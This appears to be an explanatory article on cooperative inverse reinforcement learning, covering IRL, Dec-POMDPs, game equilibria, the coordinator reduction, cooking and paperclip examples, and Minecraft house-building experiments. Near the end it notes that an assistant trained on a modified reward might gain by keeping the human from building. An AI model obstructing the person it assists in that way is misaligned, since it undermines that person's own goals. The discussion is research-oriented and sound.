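# Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning with several learners and adversaries

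## Background: inferring goals, planning and games

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a mathematical model of a machine that works for a person and must learn as it works what the person wants. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) at the University of California, Berkeley proposed it in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The paper describes a game between a human and an assistant (called a "robot" in the paper) who receive the same reward, but only the human knows what it depends on.

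Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, raised the worry behind CIRL in 1960, when he warned that people who give a goal to a machine they cannot easily interrupt need to be certain it is the goal they actually want. People are not very good at specifying the goals they want. In a well-known textbook example, designers reward a vacuum robot for cleaning up dirt, and its best policy is to repeatedly dump the dirt and clean it up again. One response is to write the goal down more carefully. CIRL instead has the machine treat the goal as unknown and the human's behaviour as evidence about it.

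In a simple example of the theory, a human is about to cook and has a recipe in mind, either soup or salad. An assistant in the kitchen can chop, boil and fetch, but does not know which recipe it is.

### A cook who knows the recipe

Suppose first that the human cooks alone. A Markov decision process (MDP) describes the situation with a set of states s (what is in the pot, what is on the board), a set of actions a, probabilities p(s′|s,a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward r(s,a) for each step. A discount factor γ, usually below 1, makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, however the kitchen got into that state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the value V(s) of a state is the expected discounted reward that the best policy collects from there on. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

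V(s) = maxₐ [ r(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a) V(s′) ]

In words, a state is worth the best available sum of reward now and discounted value later. Rawat and Rust (2026) give the standard argument that exactly one function V solves this equation in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Applying the right-hand side to any two guesses at V shrinks the gap between them to at most γ times its previous size, so repeating the step makes every guess converge to the same function. Picking a maximising action in each state then gives an optimal policy, so the cook never has to choose at random. Two actions may tie, so there can be several optimal policies, all with the same value.

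### Inferring the recipe from the cooking

In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), an observer watches the cook, assumes that the cook acts optimally, and looks for a reward function that would make the observed behaviour optimal. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out this problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They identified its main difficulty as degeneracy, which means that many reward functions fit the same behaviour.

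*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) lists several reasons why observed behaviour does not determine a unique reward function. If the reward is the same for everything, every policy is optimal. Doubling all rewards does not change which policies are optimal. The same behaviour may also be optimal under two sensible goals, since a person chopping an onion could be making soup or salad.

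There is also a less obvious family of look-alikes. Attach an arbitrary number h(s) to every state and replace the reward by

r(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a) h(s′) − h(s)

The cook gains a bonus for arriving in a state and loses it on leaving, so the best policy doesn't change. The ambiguity is harmless for predicting this cook in this kitchen, but not when the kitchen changes. As Rawat and Rust explain, two rewards that lead to the same behaviour under one set of transition probabilities can lead to different behaviour under another. For an assistant, a changed kitchen is the normal case, because it has its own arms and will meet situations that the human never faced while it watched. Watching the same person in more than one environment helps reduce the ambiguity. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof by Cao and colleagues that behaviour in two environments with sufficiently different transition probabilities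 determines the reward up to a constant.

In practice, researchers add an assumption that picks one reward, or a probability distribution over rewards, out of the set. Ng and Russell preferred the reward that most sharply separates the observed policy from other policies. Bayesian versions start with a prior probability for each reward function and update it with every observed action. IRL can work at scale in this way. Rawat and Rust describe a 360-million-parameter model of travellers' route preferences that researchers fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips. The model improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

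Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found two flaws in having an assistant watch a person, infer their reward and then maximise it. One is easy to repair. If the assistant inferred from a person's morning behaviour that they want coffee, and adopted that reward as its own, it would try to get coffee for itself. The assistant should instead have one fixed objective, to maximise the human's reward, which it pursues better as it learns what that reward is.

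The other flaw is more fundamental, because efficient behaviour is often poor teaching. Someone who makes coffee as fast as possible in front of a passive assistant conveys little. The assistant would learn more if the person explained the steps and showed where the spare coffee is, and if it could ask about the button with the steam symbol and perhaps brew a bad first cup itself. Standard IRL excludes all of this because it assumes that the human performs the task as well as possible, as if nobody were watching. In the kitchen, a soup cook might save a minute by chopping the onion first, but putting the pot on first lets the assistant infer the recipe. Whether that is worth the extra minute depends on how the assistant interprets the pot, and the right interpretation depends on how the human chooses, so the problem now has two decision-makers.

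### An assistant who has to guess

We assume for now that the human's habits are fixed and do not change in response to the assistant. The assistant then faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an MDP in which the decision-maker receives observations that depend on the state but cannot see the whole state. Here the hidden part is the recipe, an instance of what the CIRL literature calls the reward parameter, θ. The assistant's policy can depend on everything it has seen so far, but the assistant does not need to store that history. It can keep a belief, a probability distribution over what it cannot see, and plan as if the belief were the state. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) is the standard reference for this kind of planning.

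Say the assistant starts at 50 per cent for soup. The human fills a pot with water, which soup cooks do at this stage 60 per cent of the time and salad cooks 20 per cent of the time (some salads need boiled potatoes). Bayes' rule gives

P(soup | pot) = (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75

Another independent clue of the same strength, such as a stock cube on the counter, would raise the belief to 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.9.

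Suppose the right preparation saves ten minutes, the wrong one wastes ten, and asking a question takes three minutes but settles the matter. If the assistant assigns soup a probability of 0.75, guessing soup saves 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 10 = 5 minutes on average, while asking saves 10 − 3 = 7, so the assistant should ask. At 0.9, guessing saves 8 minutes on average, so the assistant should start on the soup. The two options are equally good at 0.85. The assistant asks because the answer improves its next action, without needing a separate reward for curiosity.

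The inference here depends heavily on the figures of 60 and 20 per cent, which come from a model of the human. A human who knows that the assistant is watching may fill the pot early as a signal, and then the figures are wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues distinguish their model on this point from earlier work by Fern and colleagues (2014), who treated the human as part of the environment and therefore unable to decide to teach.

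### Two decision-makers with one reward

A decentralised POMDP (Dec-POMDP) has several players who share one reward but receive different observations. For example, the human in the pantry sees that the lentils have run out, while the assistant at the stove sees that the pot is boiling over. Each player acts on its own history. A solution is a joint policy, with one rule per player, that maximises the expected shared reward.

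Dec-POMDPs are much harder to solve than MDPs or POMDPs. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2000) compares the models for tasks of limited length. An MDP can be solved in polynomial time, while exact methods for a POMDP take exponential time in the worst case. Solving a Dec-POMDP is complete for nondeterministic exponential time even with only two players, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists and the worst case most likely takes doubly exponential time.

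Their proof illustrates why by encoding a puzzle in which two players each see one position on an enormous grid, without knowing the other's position, and name a tile for it. The team loses reward if the two tiles clash, for instance because the positions are neighbours and the tiles do not fit side by side. To avoid a clash in every case, both policies must contain the same consistent tiling of the whole grid. The players cannot rely on the single belief that made the POMDP manageable, because each would also need beliefs about what the other has seen and what the other concludes from it.

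A CIRL game is formally a Dec-POMDP, yet Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that it reduces to an ordinary POMDP.

### Players with different rewards

Littman (1994), in *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that only one agent in an MDP can adapt; all others are part of the environment, so their behaviour is fixed. A Markov game allows several adaptive agents. Their joint actions change a shared state, and each agent has its own reward function. If the reward functions are identical, as in CIRL, the game is called common-payoff. If one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss, it is zero-sum. Games between these two extremes are called general-sum.

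In any of these games, a best response is a policy that does as well as possible against fixed policies of the others. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies that are all best responses to one another, so that no player gains by changing only its own. With Uᵢ for player i's expected reward and −i for everyone else, the condition is

Uᵢ(πᵢ*, π₋ᵢ*) ≥ Uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ*) for every player i and every alternative policy πᵢ

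Suppose both recipes are now common knowledge, and the human and the assistant each start preparing one of them without seeing what the other does. The table gives the rewards in two versions of the game. In one, they share a reward. In the other, the manufacturer earns a commission on salad kits and has included it in the assistant's reward.

| What they prepare | Shared reward (each receives) | With the commission (human, assistant) |
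|---|---|---|
| Both soup | 10 | 10, 6 |
| Both salad | 6 | 6, 10 |
| One of each | 0 | 0, 0 |

With the shared reward, the best outcome is soup, which gives 10, and the policies that produce it are an optimal policy pair. They are also a Nash equilibrium. But so are the policies that produce salad, which gives 6, because either player who switches alone gets 0. Equilibrium is therefore a weaker condition than optimality, even when the players want the same thing. If salad also gave 10, there would be two optimal pairs and the rewards would provide no basis for choosing between them. If the human then followed one pair and the assistant the other, they would get 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this coordination problem and leave it to later work.

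With the commission, "optimal" is no longer well defined. Soup and salad are both still equilibria, but the human prefers one and the assistant the other, and no common scale ranks them. There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which the human prepares soup with probability 0.625 and the assistant with probability 0.375. Each then averages 3.75, less than either would get from the dish it likes less. A single decision-maker has an optimal policy because each policy has one value and the policy with the highest value is best. In this game, a policy's value depends on the other player's policy, and each outcome has a separate value for each player.

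Commitment can settle such a game. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, a leader fixes its policy first, anticipating that the follower will see it and best-respond. If the follower has several best responses, the definition must specify which one it picks. An assistant built to always prepare salad gets a payoff of 10, since the human can only join in or go hungry. A human who credibly commits to soup also gets 10. In the shared-reward version, having a leader removes the bad equilibrium.

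Zero-sum games are closer to the single-agent case because "optimal" still has a clear meaning. At an equilibrium, neither player can improve its result by changing only its own policy, and all equilibria give the same value. An optimal policy guarantees the best result a player can secure against the worst opponent, though another policy may do better against a careless one. Randomizing is never necessary in an MDP, but it can be in a zero-sum game. Suppose the human hides the last bar of chocolate from a housemate in one of two cupboards. Any fixed habit fails once the housemate learns it, while choosing by coin flip saves the bar half the time, whatever the housemate does. Littman also used a simple two-player game to show that an optimal policy can be probabilistic.

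Research on aligning language models now uses most of this vocabulary. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sorts recent methods by whether people's preferences are broadly shared or in conflict, whether the players move simultaneously or in sequence, and whether one system adapts to a changing world or several evolve together. Within the preference category, it separates plain optimisation from two-player and multi-player games. In many of the two-player methods, which are zero-sum or nearly so, a model plays against a version of itself, and training aims for a Nash equilibrium, a policy whose answers win at least half of their comparisons with any other policy's. The paper does not sort methods by which player knows the goal, although the problem in CIRL arises because the human knows it and the robot does not.

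Which features of a shared environment let us treat two decision-makers as one planner with a belief? A common reward is one candidate, but the Dec-POMDP results show that it is not enough by itself. When one of these features is missing, what should replace the optimal policy pair?

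## One human and one assistant: the original game and its reduction to a single planning problem

Two decision-makers' choices can be reduced to a single planning problem if both see all the same things except one fact that only one of them knows from the start. In a CIRL game, that fact is the reward parameter θ, which the human learns before the first move and the assistant never observes directly.

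### The game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define a CIRL game as a tuple, written here with H and A for the two players' sets of actions:

M = ⟨S, {H, A}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩

The table explains each symbol and shows what it stands for in an example, a small cooking game from Hadfield-Menell (2021), *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*. The human wants either a sandwich (two units of bread, one of meat) or tomato soup (one of bread, one of meat, two of tomatoes).

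| Symbol | Meaning | In the cooking game |
|---|---|---|
| S | states of the world | how many units of each ingredient are ready (0, 1 or 2) |
| H, A | actions of the human and of the assistant | prepare one unit of an ingredient, or do nothing |
| T | probability of each next state, given the state and both actions | the new units join the others |
| Θ | possible reward parameters | sandwich, soup |
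| R(s, h, a; θ) | reward that both players receive | 1 if the desired recipe is ready, otherwise 0 |
| P₀ | prior probability of each first state and θ | nothing is ready, and both recipes are equally likely |
| γ | discount factor | an earlier meal is worth more |

The game begins with a random draw of the first state and θ from P₀. Both players know P₀, but only the human sees θ. At each step, both players see the current state and choose their actions at the same time. They then receive the same reward and see each other's actions, and T determines the next state. This repeats with the same θ. The game can also represent turn-taking by giving the waiting player only one action, which does nothing.

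A human policy maps θ and the history of states and actions to an action. An assistant policy maps the history alone to an action. The history must leave out the rewards, because an assistant that saw a reward of 1 when the sandwich was finished would know θ without any inference.

An optimal policy pair maximises the expected value of Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, hₜ, aₜ; θ). The expectation is over both θ and chance events in the kitchen, so the pair has to do well on average across all the goals the human might have. The formula includes no separate reward for teaching, so the human teaches when the expected gain in reward from a better-informed assistant is larger than the reward lost by teaching.

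### A coordinator who knows only what both players know

The step that simplifies this game comes from control engineering. In *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012) studied teams of controllers who share some observations and keep others to themselves. They imagined a coordinator who knows only what all the members know. The coordinator gives each member a prescription, a rule that assigns an action to each thing the member might privately know, because the right action may depend on something only that member has seen.

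In their smallest example, two controllers both see a shared bit, each also sees a private bit, and each chooses between two actions. A strategy specifies an action for each of the four combinations of bits, so each controller has 2⁴ = 16 strategies and the team has 16 × 16 = 256 pairs to compare. The coordinator looks at the shared bit first, so a prescription only specifies an action for each value of the private bit. Each controller then has 2² = 4 prescriptions, which gives 4 × 4 = 16 pairs for each value of the shared bit, or 32 in total instead of 256.

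In a CIRL game the assistant has no private information, so its prescription is just an action a. The human privately knows θ, so the human's prescription is a function δ from Θ to H, such as "bread if you want a sandwich, tomatoes if you want soup". At each step the coordinator picks a pair (δ, a), observes the human's action, and picks the next pair.

This is a POMDP with one decision-maker. Its hidden state is the pair (s, θ), so there are |S|·|Θ| hidden states, or 27 × 2 = 54 in the cooking game. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that for every pair of policies in the original game, there is a POMDP policy with the same expected reward, and vice versa.

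The coordinator can reproduce any pair of human and assistant policies. After each history, it issues a prescription giving the action that the human policy would choose for each θ, together with the action that the assistant policy would choose. Conversely, the two players can carry out any coordinator policy without messages or an actual coordinator. The policy depends only on things that both players have seen, so each can work out the coordinator's instructions alone, and the human then looks up the true θ in the prescription. Every policy pair therefore has a coordinator policy with the same expected reward, and vice versa, so solving the POMDP yields an optimal pair.

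The coordinator's belief b about θ is easy to update. When the human takes action h, every θ for which δ prescribed something else drops out, and the remaining probabilities rescale to add up to 1:

b′(θ) = b(θ) / (total prior belief in all values to which δ assigns h), if δ(θ) = h, and b′(θ) = 0 otherwise

The value of a state and a belief then satisfies a Bellman equation much like the solitary cook's:

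V(s, b) = max over (δ, a) of Σ_θ b(θ) [ R(s, δ(θ), a; θ) + γ Σₛ′ T(s′|s, δ(θ), a) V(s′, b′) ]

Here b′ is the belief after seeing δ(θ). As in any POMDP, the belief is a sufficient statistic for the history, so the assistant can choose its action using only the current state and b. The human uses the state, b and θ. The human needs b because the value of teaching the assistant something depends on what it already believes. The human can calculate b, having seen everything the assistant has seen. This removes the need for beliefs about beliefs, which make a general Dec-POMDP unwieldy.

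In the cooking game, suppose the assistant starts with meat, which both recipes need. If the human follows the prescription "bread for a sandwich, tomatoes for soup", their first action reveals the recipe, and Hadfield-Menell shows that the pair always finishes in two rounds. A human who cooks as if alone might well start with meat too, which gives the assistant no information about the recipe, and the meal can then take three rounds. When the human starts with bread, the optimal assistant infers that they want a sandwich, because a human following the prescription would have started soup with tomatoes. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning would miss this inference and treat bread as weak evidence, since both recipes contain it.

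The coordinator also doesn't need to estimate how often soup cooks fill the pot first, because it chooses the human's rule and so decides how much each action will reveal.

### What the reduction saves and what stays hard

The coordinator method also applies to other Dec-POMDPs, but the hidden state must then include everything each player has privately observed so far. If both players received one private yes-or-no observation per step, each would have 2¹⁰ possible histories after ten steps, which makes more than a million combinations for the pair. In a CIRL game, the only private information is θ, which stays fixed, so the hidden state doesn't grow with the number of steps.

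This is why the NEXP-completeness result for general Dec-POMDPs doesn't carry over. Bernstein and colleagues note that POMDPs of limited length are PSPACE-complete, so they are among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

Solving a POMDP can still take exponential time, and the reduction moves part of the difficulty from the states to the actions. At each step, the coordinator chooses one of |H|^|Θ| prescriptions together with one of the assistant's |A| actions. In the cooking game, that gives 4² × 4 = 64 joint choices, where the assistant alone would have four. With ten recipes, there would be over four million. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) concludes that the plain reduction is usable only for very small games, and proposes a faster method that computes the human's best action for each θ directly.

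Measured running times confirm this. Hadfield-Menell reports tests of the plain reduction on a version of the cooking game with only two ingredients. An exact solver took 4.4 seconds with two recipes and 395 seconds with three. With four recipes, the coordinator had 243 joint choices per step, and the solver used up 16 gigabytes of memory and failed.

Some of the difficulty is present even without long-range planning. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a game in which the human sees θ and acts, the assistant sees the action and replies, and the round ends. The assistant's policy fixes a reply to each human action, so a human who knows the policy chooses the combination of action and reply that is best for the true θ. It is hard to find a policy whose fixed number of combinations serves many different goals well.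 With ten possible goals and four actions for each player, there are already 4¹⁰ × 4⁴, or about 268 million, pairs of human and assistant policies.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm playing this game repeatedly can guarantee, in the long run, more than a fraction 1 − 1/e (about 63 per cent) of what the best fixed pair would earn. The proof assumes, as most computer scientists believe, that RP ≠ NP, meaning that fast randomised algorithms cannot solve every problem in NP. The limit is for the worst case, so it may not hold in a particular kitchen, but it rules out a general method that is both fast and nearly optimal.

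The reduction is therefore more useful for describing optimal play than for computing it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) says that POMDP planning is too burdensome for the reduction to be used on practical problems. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also conceded that the reduced problem "may still be very challenging". They valued the theorem partly because it justifies approximate methods that track the assistant's belief and ignore the rest of the history.

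### Paperclips and staples

One game is small enough to solve by hand. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a human and an assistant make office supplies. The human acts first, in a learning phase, and the assistant acts second, in a deployment phase. An action (p, q) produces p paperclips and q staples, worth

θp + (1 − θ)q

so a θ near 1 means that the human cares mostly about paperclips, and a θ near 0 mostly about staples. The prior on θ is uniform between 0 and 1. The human can make (0,2), (1,1) or (2,0). The assistant can make (0,90), (50,50) or (90,0), so most of the output depends on its choice, and an even split costs it some efficiency.

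Suppose the human makes whatever is worth most, as inverse reinforcement learning assumes. The human then makes two staples if θ is below 0.5 and two paperclips if it is above. At exactly 0.5 all three actions are worth the same, and we let the human make one of each.

An assistant that sees two staples infers that θ lies between 0 and 0.5. The reward is linear in θ, so the assistant only needs the mean of its belief, which is 0.25. At that value, 90 staples are worth 90 × 0.75 = 67.5 and 50 of each item are worth 50, so it makes 90 staples. By symmetry, it responds to two paperclips by making 90 paperclips, and to one of each by making 50 of each. This policy is the assistant's best response to an expert demonstration, and it amounts to inverse reinforcement learning followed by acting on the average inferred reward.

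Now let θ be 0.49. The human is nearly indifferent between the two products, but two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so the expert makes staples. The assistant follows with 90 more, and the total is

92 × 0.51 = 46.92

If the human makes one of each instead, the assistant makes 50 of each and the total is 51. The human gives up 0.02 in the demonstration to gain 4.1 from what the assistant does next.

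A human who anticipates these replies is really choosing among three totals: (0,92), (51,51) and (92,0). For θ below one half, the choice is between 92(1 − θ) and 51. They are equal when

92(1 − θ) = 51, so θ = 41/92 ≈ 0.446

By symmetry, the upper threshold is 51/92 (about 0.554). Between the two thresholds, the human should make one of each, even though two of a kind would be worth more in the demonstration itself.

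The assistant's replies are still the best ones under this new policy. Two staples now indicate that θ is below 41/92, with a mean of about 0.22, so 90 staples are an even better reply than before. One of each now indicates a θ in the middle range, with a mean of 0.5, so 50 of each is still the best reply. The two policies are best responses to each other. They are also the optimal pair, because the assistant has 3³ = 27 possible sets of replies and no other set gives a higher average.

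Under the uniform prior, the expert's average total is

2 ∫₀^(1/2) 92(1 − θ) dθ = 69

and the teaching human's is

2 ∫₀^(41/92) 92(1 − θ) dθ + 51 × 10/92 ≈ 63.73 + 5.54 = 69.27

The average gain is only 0.27 because the two policies differ for just 11 per cent of the possible values of θ. For those values, the gain averages 2.5. There is also hardly any room for further improvement, since an assistant that knew θ from the outset, working with an expert human, would average 69.28.

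Making one of each over a wider range of θ would not help. If the human did so for every θ between 1/3 and 2/3, the assistant's replies would stay the same, but the average would drop to 68.11, below the expert's. Making one of each is useful only when the human wants a balanced response, and a human with θ = 0.35 gets 51 in total that way, against 59.8 from demonstrating only staples.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the example to prove that expert demonstration and inverse reinforcement learning do not always form a Nash equilibrium. The assistant's method is right if the human behaves like an expert, but a human who understands the method does better by behaving differently. They conclude that designers should expect experienced users to break the expert assumption. An assistant that still interprets every demonstration as expert behaviour may misread its most helpful users. The misreading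 does no harm in this example because the assistant's replies stay the same.

Alternating best responses produced the optimum. The assistant adjusted to the expert, the human adjusted to the assistant, and then neither could do better by changing policy alone. Nayyar and colleagues warn that this procedure does not always find the best joint policy. It can stop at an inferior equilibrium, such as the one in which both players prepare the worse dish.

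### Teaching in a grid world

To see how much teaching could matter in a larger problem, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot moving on a two-dimensional grid. The human steers for the first half of the time while the assistant watches, and then the assistant takes over. The reward at each point is a weighted sum, with weights θ, of either 3 or 10 features. Each feature is tied to a known location and fades with distance from it. The assistant infers θ with maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a standard method that assigns higher probability to better paths but allows for some noise.

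The experiment compared two simulated humans. The expert collects as much reward as possible during the demonstration. It heads for the best spot on the map and stays there, so the assistant learns where that spot is and little else. The instructive human chooses the path τ that maximises

θ·φ(τ) − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

where φ(τ) adds up the features along the path and φ_θ is the total that the assistant would expect from somebody with this θ. The first term is the reward of the demonstration. The second is a penalty for giving the assistant a misleading picture, and η sets the balance between the two. In an illustrated case with two areas of high reward, the instructive path visits both.

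The researchers drew 500 random values of θ for each number of features and tested both humans on every one. Regret here is the reward the assistant loses by acting on the weights it inferred instead of the true ones.

| Measure (lower is better) | 3 features: expert | 3 features: instructive | 10 features: expert | 10 features: instructive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret | 11.3 | 0.2 | 16.1 | 4.3 |
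| Divergence between true and inferred path predictions | 5.53 | 0.1 | 6.2 | 2.4 |
| Distance between true and inferred rewards | 9.7 | 1.0 | 15.3 | 13.3 |

With three features, instructive demonstrations removed almost all of the regret. With ten, they reduced it by 73 per cent, although the inferred rewards were only slightly closer to the true ones. Evidently, the assistant's many remaining errors were in reward values that did not determine where it should go.

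The benefit also depends on how rational the assistant expects the human to be. Hadfield-Menell varied this with a parameter β, where β = 0 describes a human who acts at random and a very large β describes one who never makes a mistake. Regret was lowest at intermediate values. An assistant that expects random behaviour learns nothing from a demonstration. One that expects perfection thinks many different rewards would produce the same path, so the human has no way to signal which is the true one.

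Computer programs played both humans in this experiment. The instructive one knew its own reward weights exactly and knew how the assistant would interpret its path. Most people know less about their own preferences and about how a machine will interpret their actions. The figures show what a teacher with this knowledge could gain when the assistant does not adapt to being taught. They are not evidence that people teach this way, and they do not measure the performance of an optimal pair of policies, in which the assistant would also adapt.

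### What the proof assumes

The reduction to a single planner depends on six conditions:

1. The human and the assistant have identical payoffs. The coordinator maximises one number, and if the assistant earned a commission on salad there would be two.
2. There is exactly one human and one assistant. Nayyar and colleagues' method can handle larger teams with a common cost, but several humans would each bring their own private θ, and the hidden state would have to contain all of them.
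3. θ is fixed, and it is the only private information. If the human also made private observations along the way, the hidden state would grow with the length of the game.
4. Both players see the state and each other's actions. Otherwise the human could no longer calculate what the assistant believes. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) points out that finding an optimal pair is NEXP-hard in general once the players may see different parts of the world.
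5. Both start from the same prior over θ. Two players who simulate the coordinator from different starting beliefs will soon be following different instructions.
6. They agree on their policies before the human sees θ, and both carry them out. The human in particular has to follow the prescription without mistakes, and real people do not reliably do that.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues single out the last condition. They write that computing an optimal policy pair is not the same as "solving" a CIRL game, because the pair describes the best that the two players can do if they coordinate perfectly in advance. The calculation treats both players as programmable, although the human is not. They suggest that the human's half of the solution could still help to train people as better teachers.

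In an example from Hadfield-Menell, a human demonstrates a task on a map with two equally good routes and uses the choice of route to tell the assistant whether to enter lava later. The opposite code would work just as well, so there are two optimal pairs. If the human uses one code and the assistant the other, the assistant enters the lava exactly when the human wants it to stay out.

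## What the assistant must assume about the human

The coordinator chooses the human's policy as well as the assistant's, but a designer can program only the assistant. Designers therefore usually assume that the human follows some fixed policy and look for the assistant's best response to it. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah et al., 2020) shows that finding this best response also amounts to solving a POMDP, which *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein et al., 2025) calls an assistance POMDP.

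### Two planning problems that look alike

The coordinator's POMDP and the assistance POMDP are easy to confuse because in both, a single decision-maker plans while θ is hidden. They differ in where the human's policy comes from.

| | Coordinator's POMDP | Assistance POMDP |
|---|---|---|
| Human's policy | The calculation chooses it | The designer assumes it |
| Choices per step with two recipes and four actions each | 64 | 4 |
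| Probability of a human action, given θ | 1 or 0, as the prescription dictates | Whatever the assumed policy gives |
| Solution | Optimal policy pair | Best response to the assumed human |

When the assistant saw a pot of water and became more confident that the human was making soup, it was solving an assistance POMDP. The assumed human policy was the assistant's figures for how often people fill a pot when making soup and when making salad.

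How well the assistant's best response works depends on the policy it assumes the human follows. In the paperclip game, assuming an expert human leads to inverse reinforcement learning, which does slightly worse than the optimal pair of policies. If the real human doesn't follow the assumed policy, the calculation no longer guarantees anything about how well the assistant will do.

### Working out the human's reply

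A human who teaches doesn't fit easily into an assistance POMDP, because their actions depend on what the assistant will do next. Malik and colleagues found a way to include such a human without searching through all the coordinator's prescriptions (*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*).

Their method evaluates conditional plans for the assistant. An example is "make meat now; then make tomatoes if the human made tomatoes, and bread if the human made bread". A plan σ consists of an action a and a follow-up plan σₕ for each human action h. Let α_σ(s, θ) be the value of following σ from state s when the human's goal is θ. A human who knows θ and expects the assistant to follow σ can work out what each action leads to:

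Q(s, θ, h) = Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, h, a) α_σₕ(s′, θ)

The human picks the best action, so the value of the plan is

α_σ(s, θ) = R(s; θ) + γ maxₕ Q(s, θ, h)

The calculation starts at the last step of the game and works backwards. At that last step, the assistant picks the plan with the highest average value under its belief about θ.

Once the assistant's plan is fixed, the best action for somebody who wants a sandwich doesn't depend on what they would have done if they had wanted soup. The calculation can therefore find the best action for one goal at a time:

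max over δ of Σ_θ b(θ) Q(s, θ, δ(θ)) = Σ_θ b(θ) maxₕ Q(s, θ, h)

The coordinator's own Bellman equation doesn't split up like this. It values the next belief, and that belief depends on the whole prescription.

The number of choices per step falls from |H|^|Θ|·|A| to |A|. If the human and the assistant each have four actions and there are ten recipes, it falls from 4,194,304 to 4. Malik and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is still optimal. The number of conditional plans still grows quickly with the length of the game, so long games remain hard to solve.

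The same calculation can handle a human who makes mistakes. In place of the best action, it uses an average over all the human's actions, weighted by how likely each one is. The most common model is the Boltzmann-rational human, who chooses actions with probability

π_H(h | s, θ) ∝ exp(β Q(s, θ, h))

With β = 1, this human picks the better of two actions 73 per cent of the time if their values differ by 1, and 95 per cent of the time if they differ by 3. The human therefore makes small mistakes often but rarely makes large ones. Because Q includes the assistant's later replies, a Boltzmann-rational human still teaches, but less reliably. Other models of human error also work, as long as the human's choice depends on the Q-values.

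When the human is imperfect, the solution changes from an optimal policy pair to something closer to a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the assistant leads and the human follows but sometimes makes mistakes.

### Cooking with the wrong model of the cook

In 2018 the new update let researchers solve much larger games. On the two-ingredient cooking game, the plain solver took several minutes with three recipes and failed with four. The modified solver took 0.11 seconds with three recipes and 0.31 seconds with six. With three ingredients, the modified solver took five seconds, while the plain one had not finished after two hours. Malik and colleagues also built the update into approximate solvers, which could handle a game with about ten billion states.

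They then compared the optimal pair with a human who cooks as if alone and an assistant who interprets the human's actions on that assumption. The optimal pair always made the right dish, while the other pair failed up to half the time. In one of the optimal solutions, a human who wants soup makes tomatoes and a human who wants a sandwich does nothing. Doing nothing would waste a turn if the human were cooking alone, but here the assistant can infer from it that the human wants a sandwich.

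Another simulation tested what happens when the assistant has the wrong model of the human. The table gives the percentage of games in which the pair made the right dish. Each game had three ingredients and four recipes. "Noisy" means Boltzmann-rational.

| How the human actually behaves | Assistant assumes a teacher | Assumes a noisy teacher | Assumes a solitary cook | Assumes a noisy solitary cook |
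|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaches | 100 | 100 | 100 | 75 |
| Teaches, noisily | 96 | 97 | 97 | 75 |
| Cooks as if alone | 74 | 69 | 70 | 67 |
| Cooks as if alone, noisily | 36 | 41 | 38 | 48 |

The human's behaviour mattered much more than the assistant's assumption. Even an assistant that expected a solitary cook made the right dish every time if the human taught without errors. However, a designer cannot directly control whether people teach.

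A pilot study with 12 people gives a little evidence that people do teach their assistants. Each participant cooked with two virtual assistants, one trained to expect teaching and one trained on inverse reinforcement learning, and the researchers told them which was which. The assistant that expected teaching did significantly better only on the hardest task, which had five recipes. Ten of the 12 participants preferred it. Many said they behaved the same way with both assistants, and one said she chose ingredients to rule out wrong recipes quickly. Ten of the 12 had a technical background and each task lasted only two steps, so the study doesn't show how well other people teach or how well people teach over a longer task.

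### Building houses in Minecraft

The cooking games had a handful of possible goals, so an assistant could keep a separate probability for each. Laidlaw and colleagues built a game with too many possible goals for that. A human and an assistant build a house together in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft, on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions. Only the human sees the blueprint, and there are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible blueprints. Each player has over 20,000 actions, though most are unavailable at any moment. Both players gain 1 point when either of them places or breaks a block correctly, and both lose 1 point when either does so incorrectly.

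The researchers first used a fixed model of the human and trained the assistant with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that tries out actions and makes the ones followed by high reward more likely. An agent trained with PPO could easily build a known house, but the assistant built nothing useful when the blueprint was hidden.

Laidlaw and colleagues think the reward was too noisy for PPO to learn from, because it also depends on what the human does and because a sensible guess about the blueprint sometimes loses a point. The clearest pattern early in training is that placing and breaking blocks tends to be wrong, so the assistant learns to leave the house alone. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks and adding a training signal for correct placement together helped slightly. But under the changed reward the two players no longer have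 the same payoff, and the researchers warn that such an assistant might gain by keeping the human from building.

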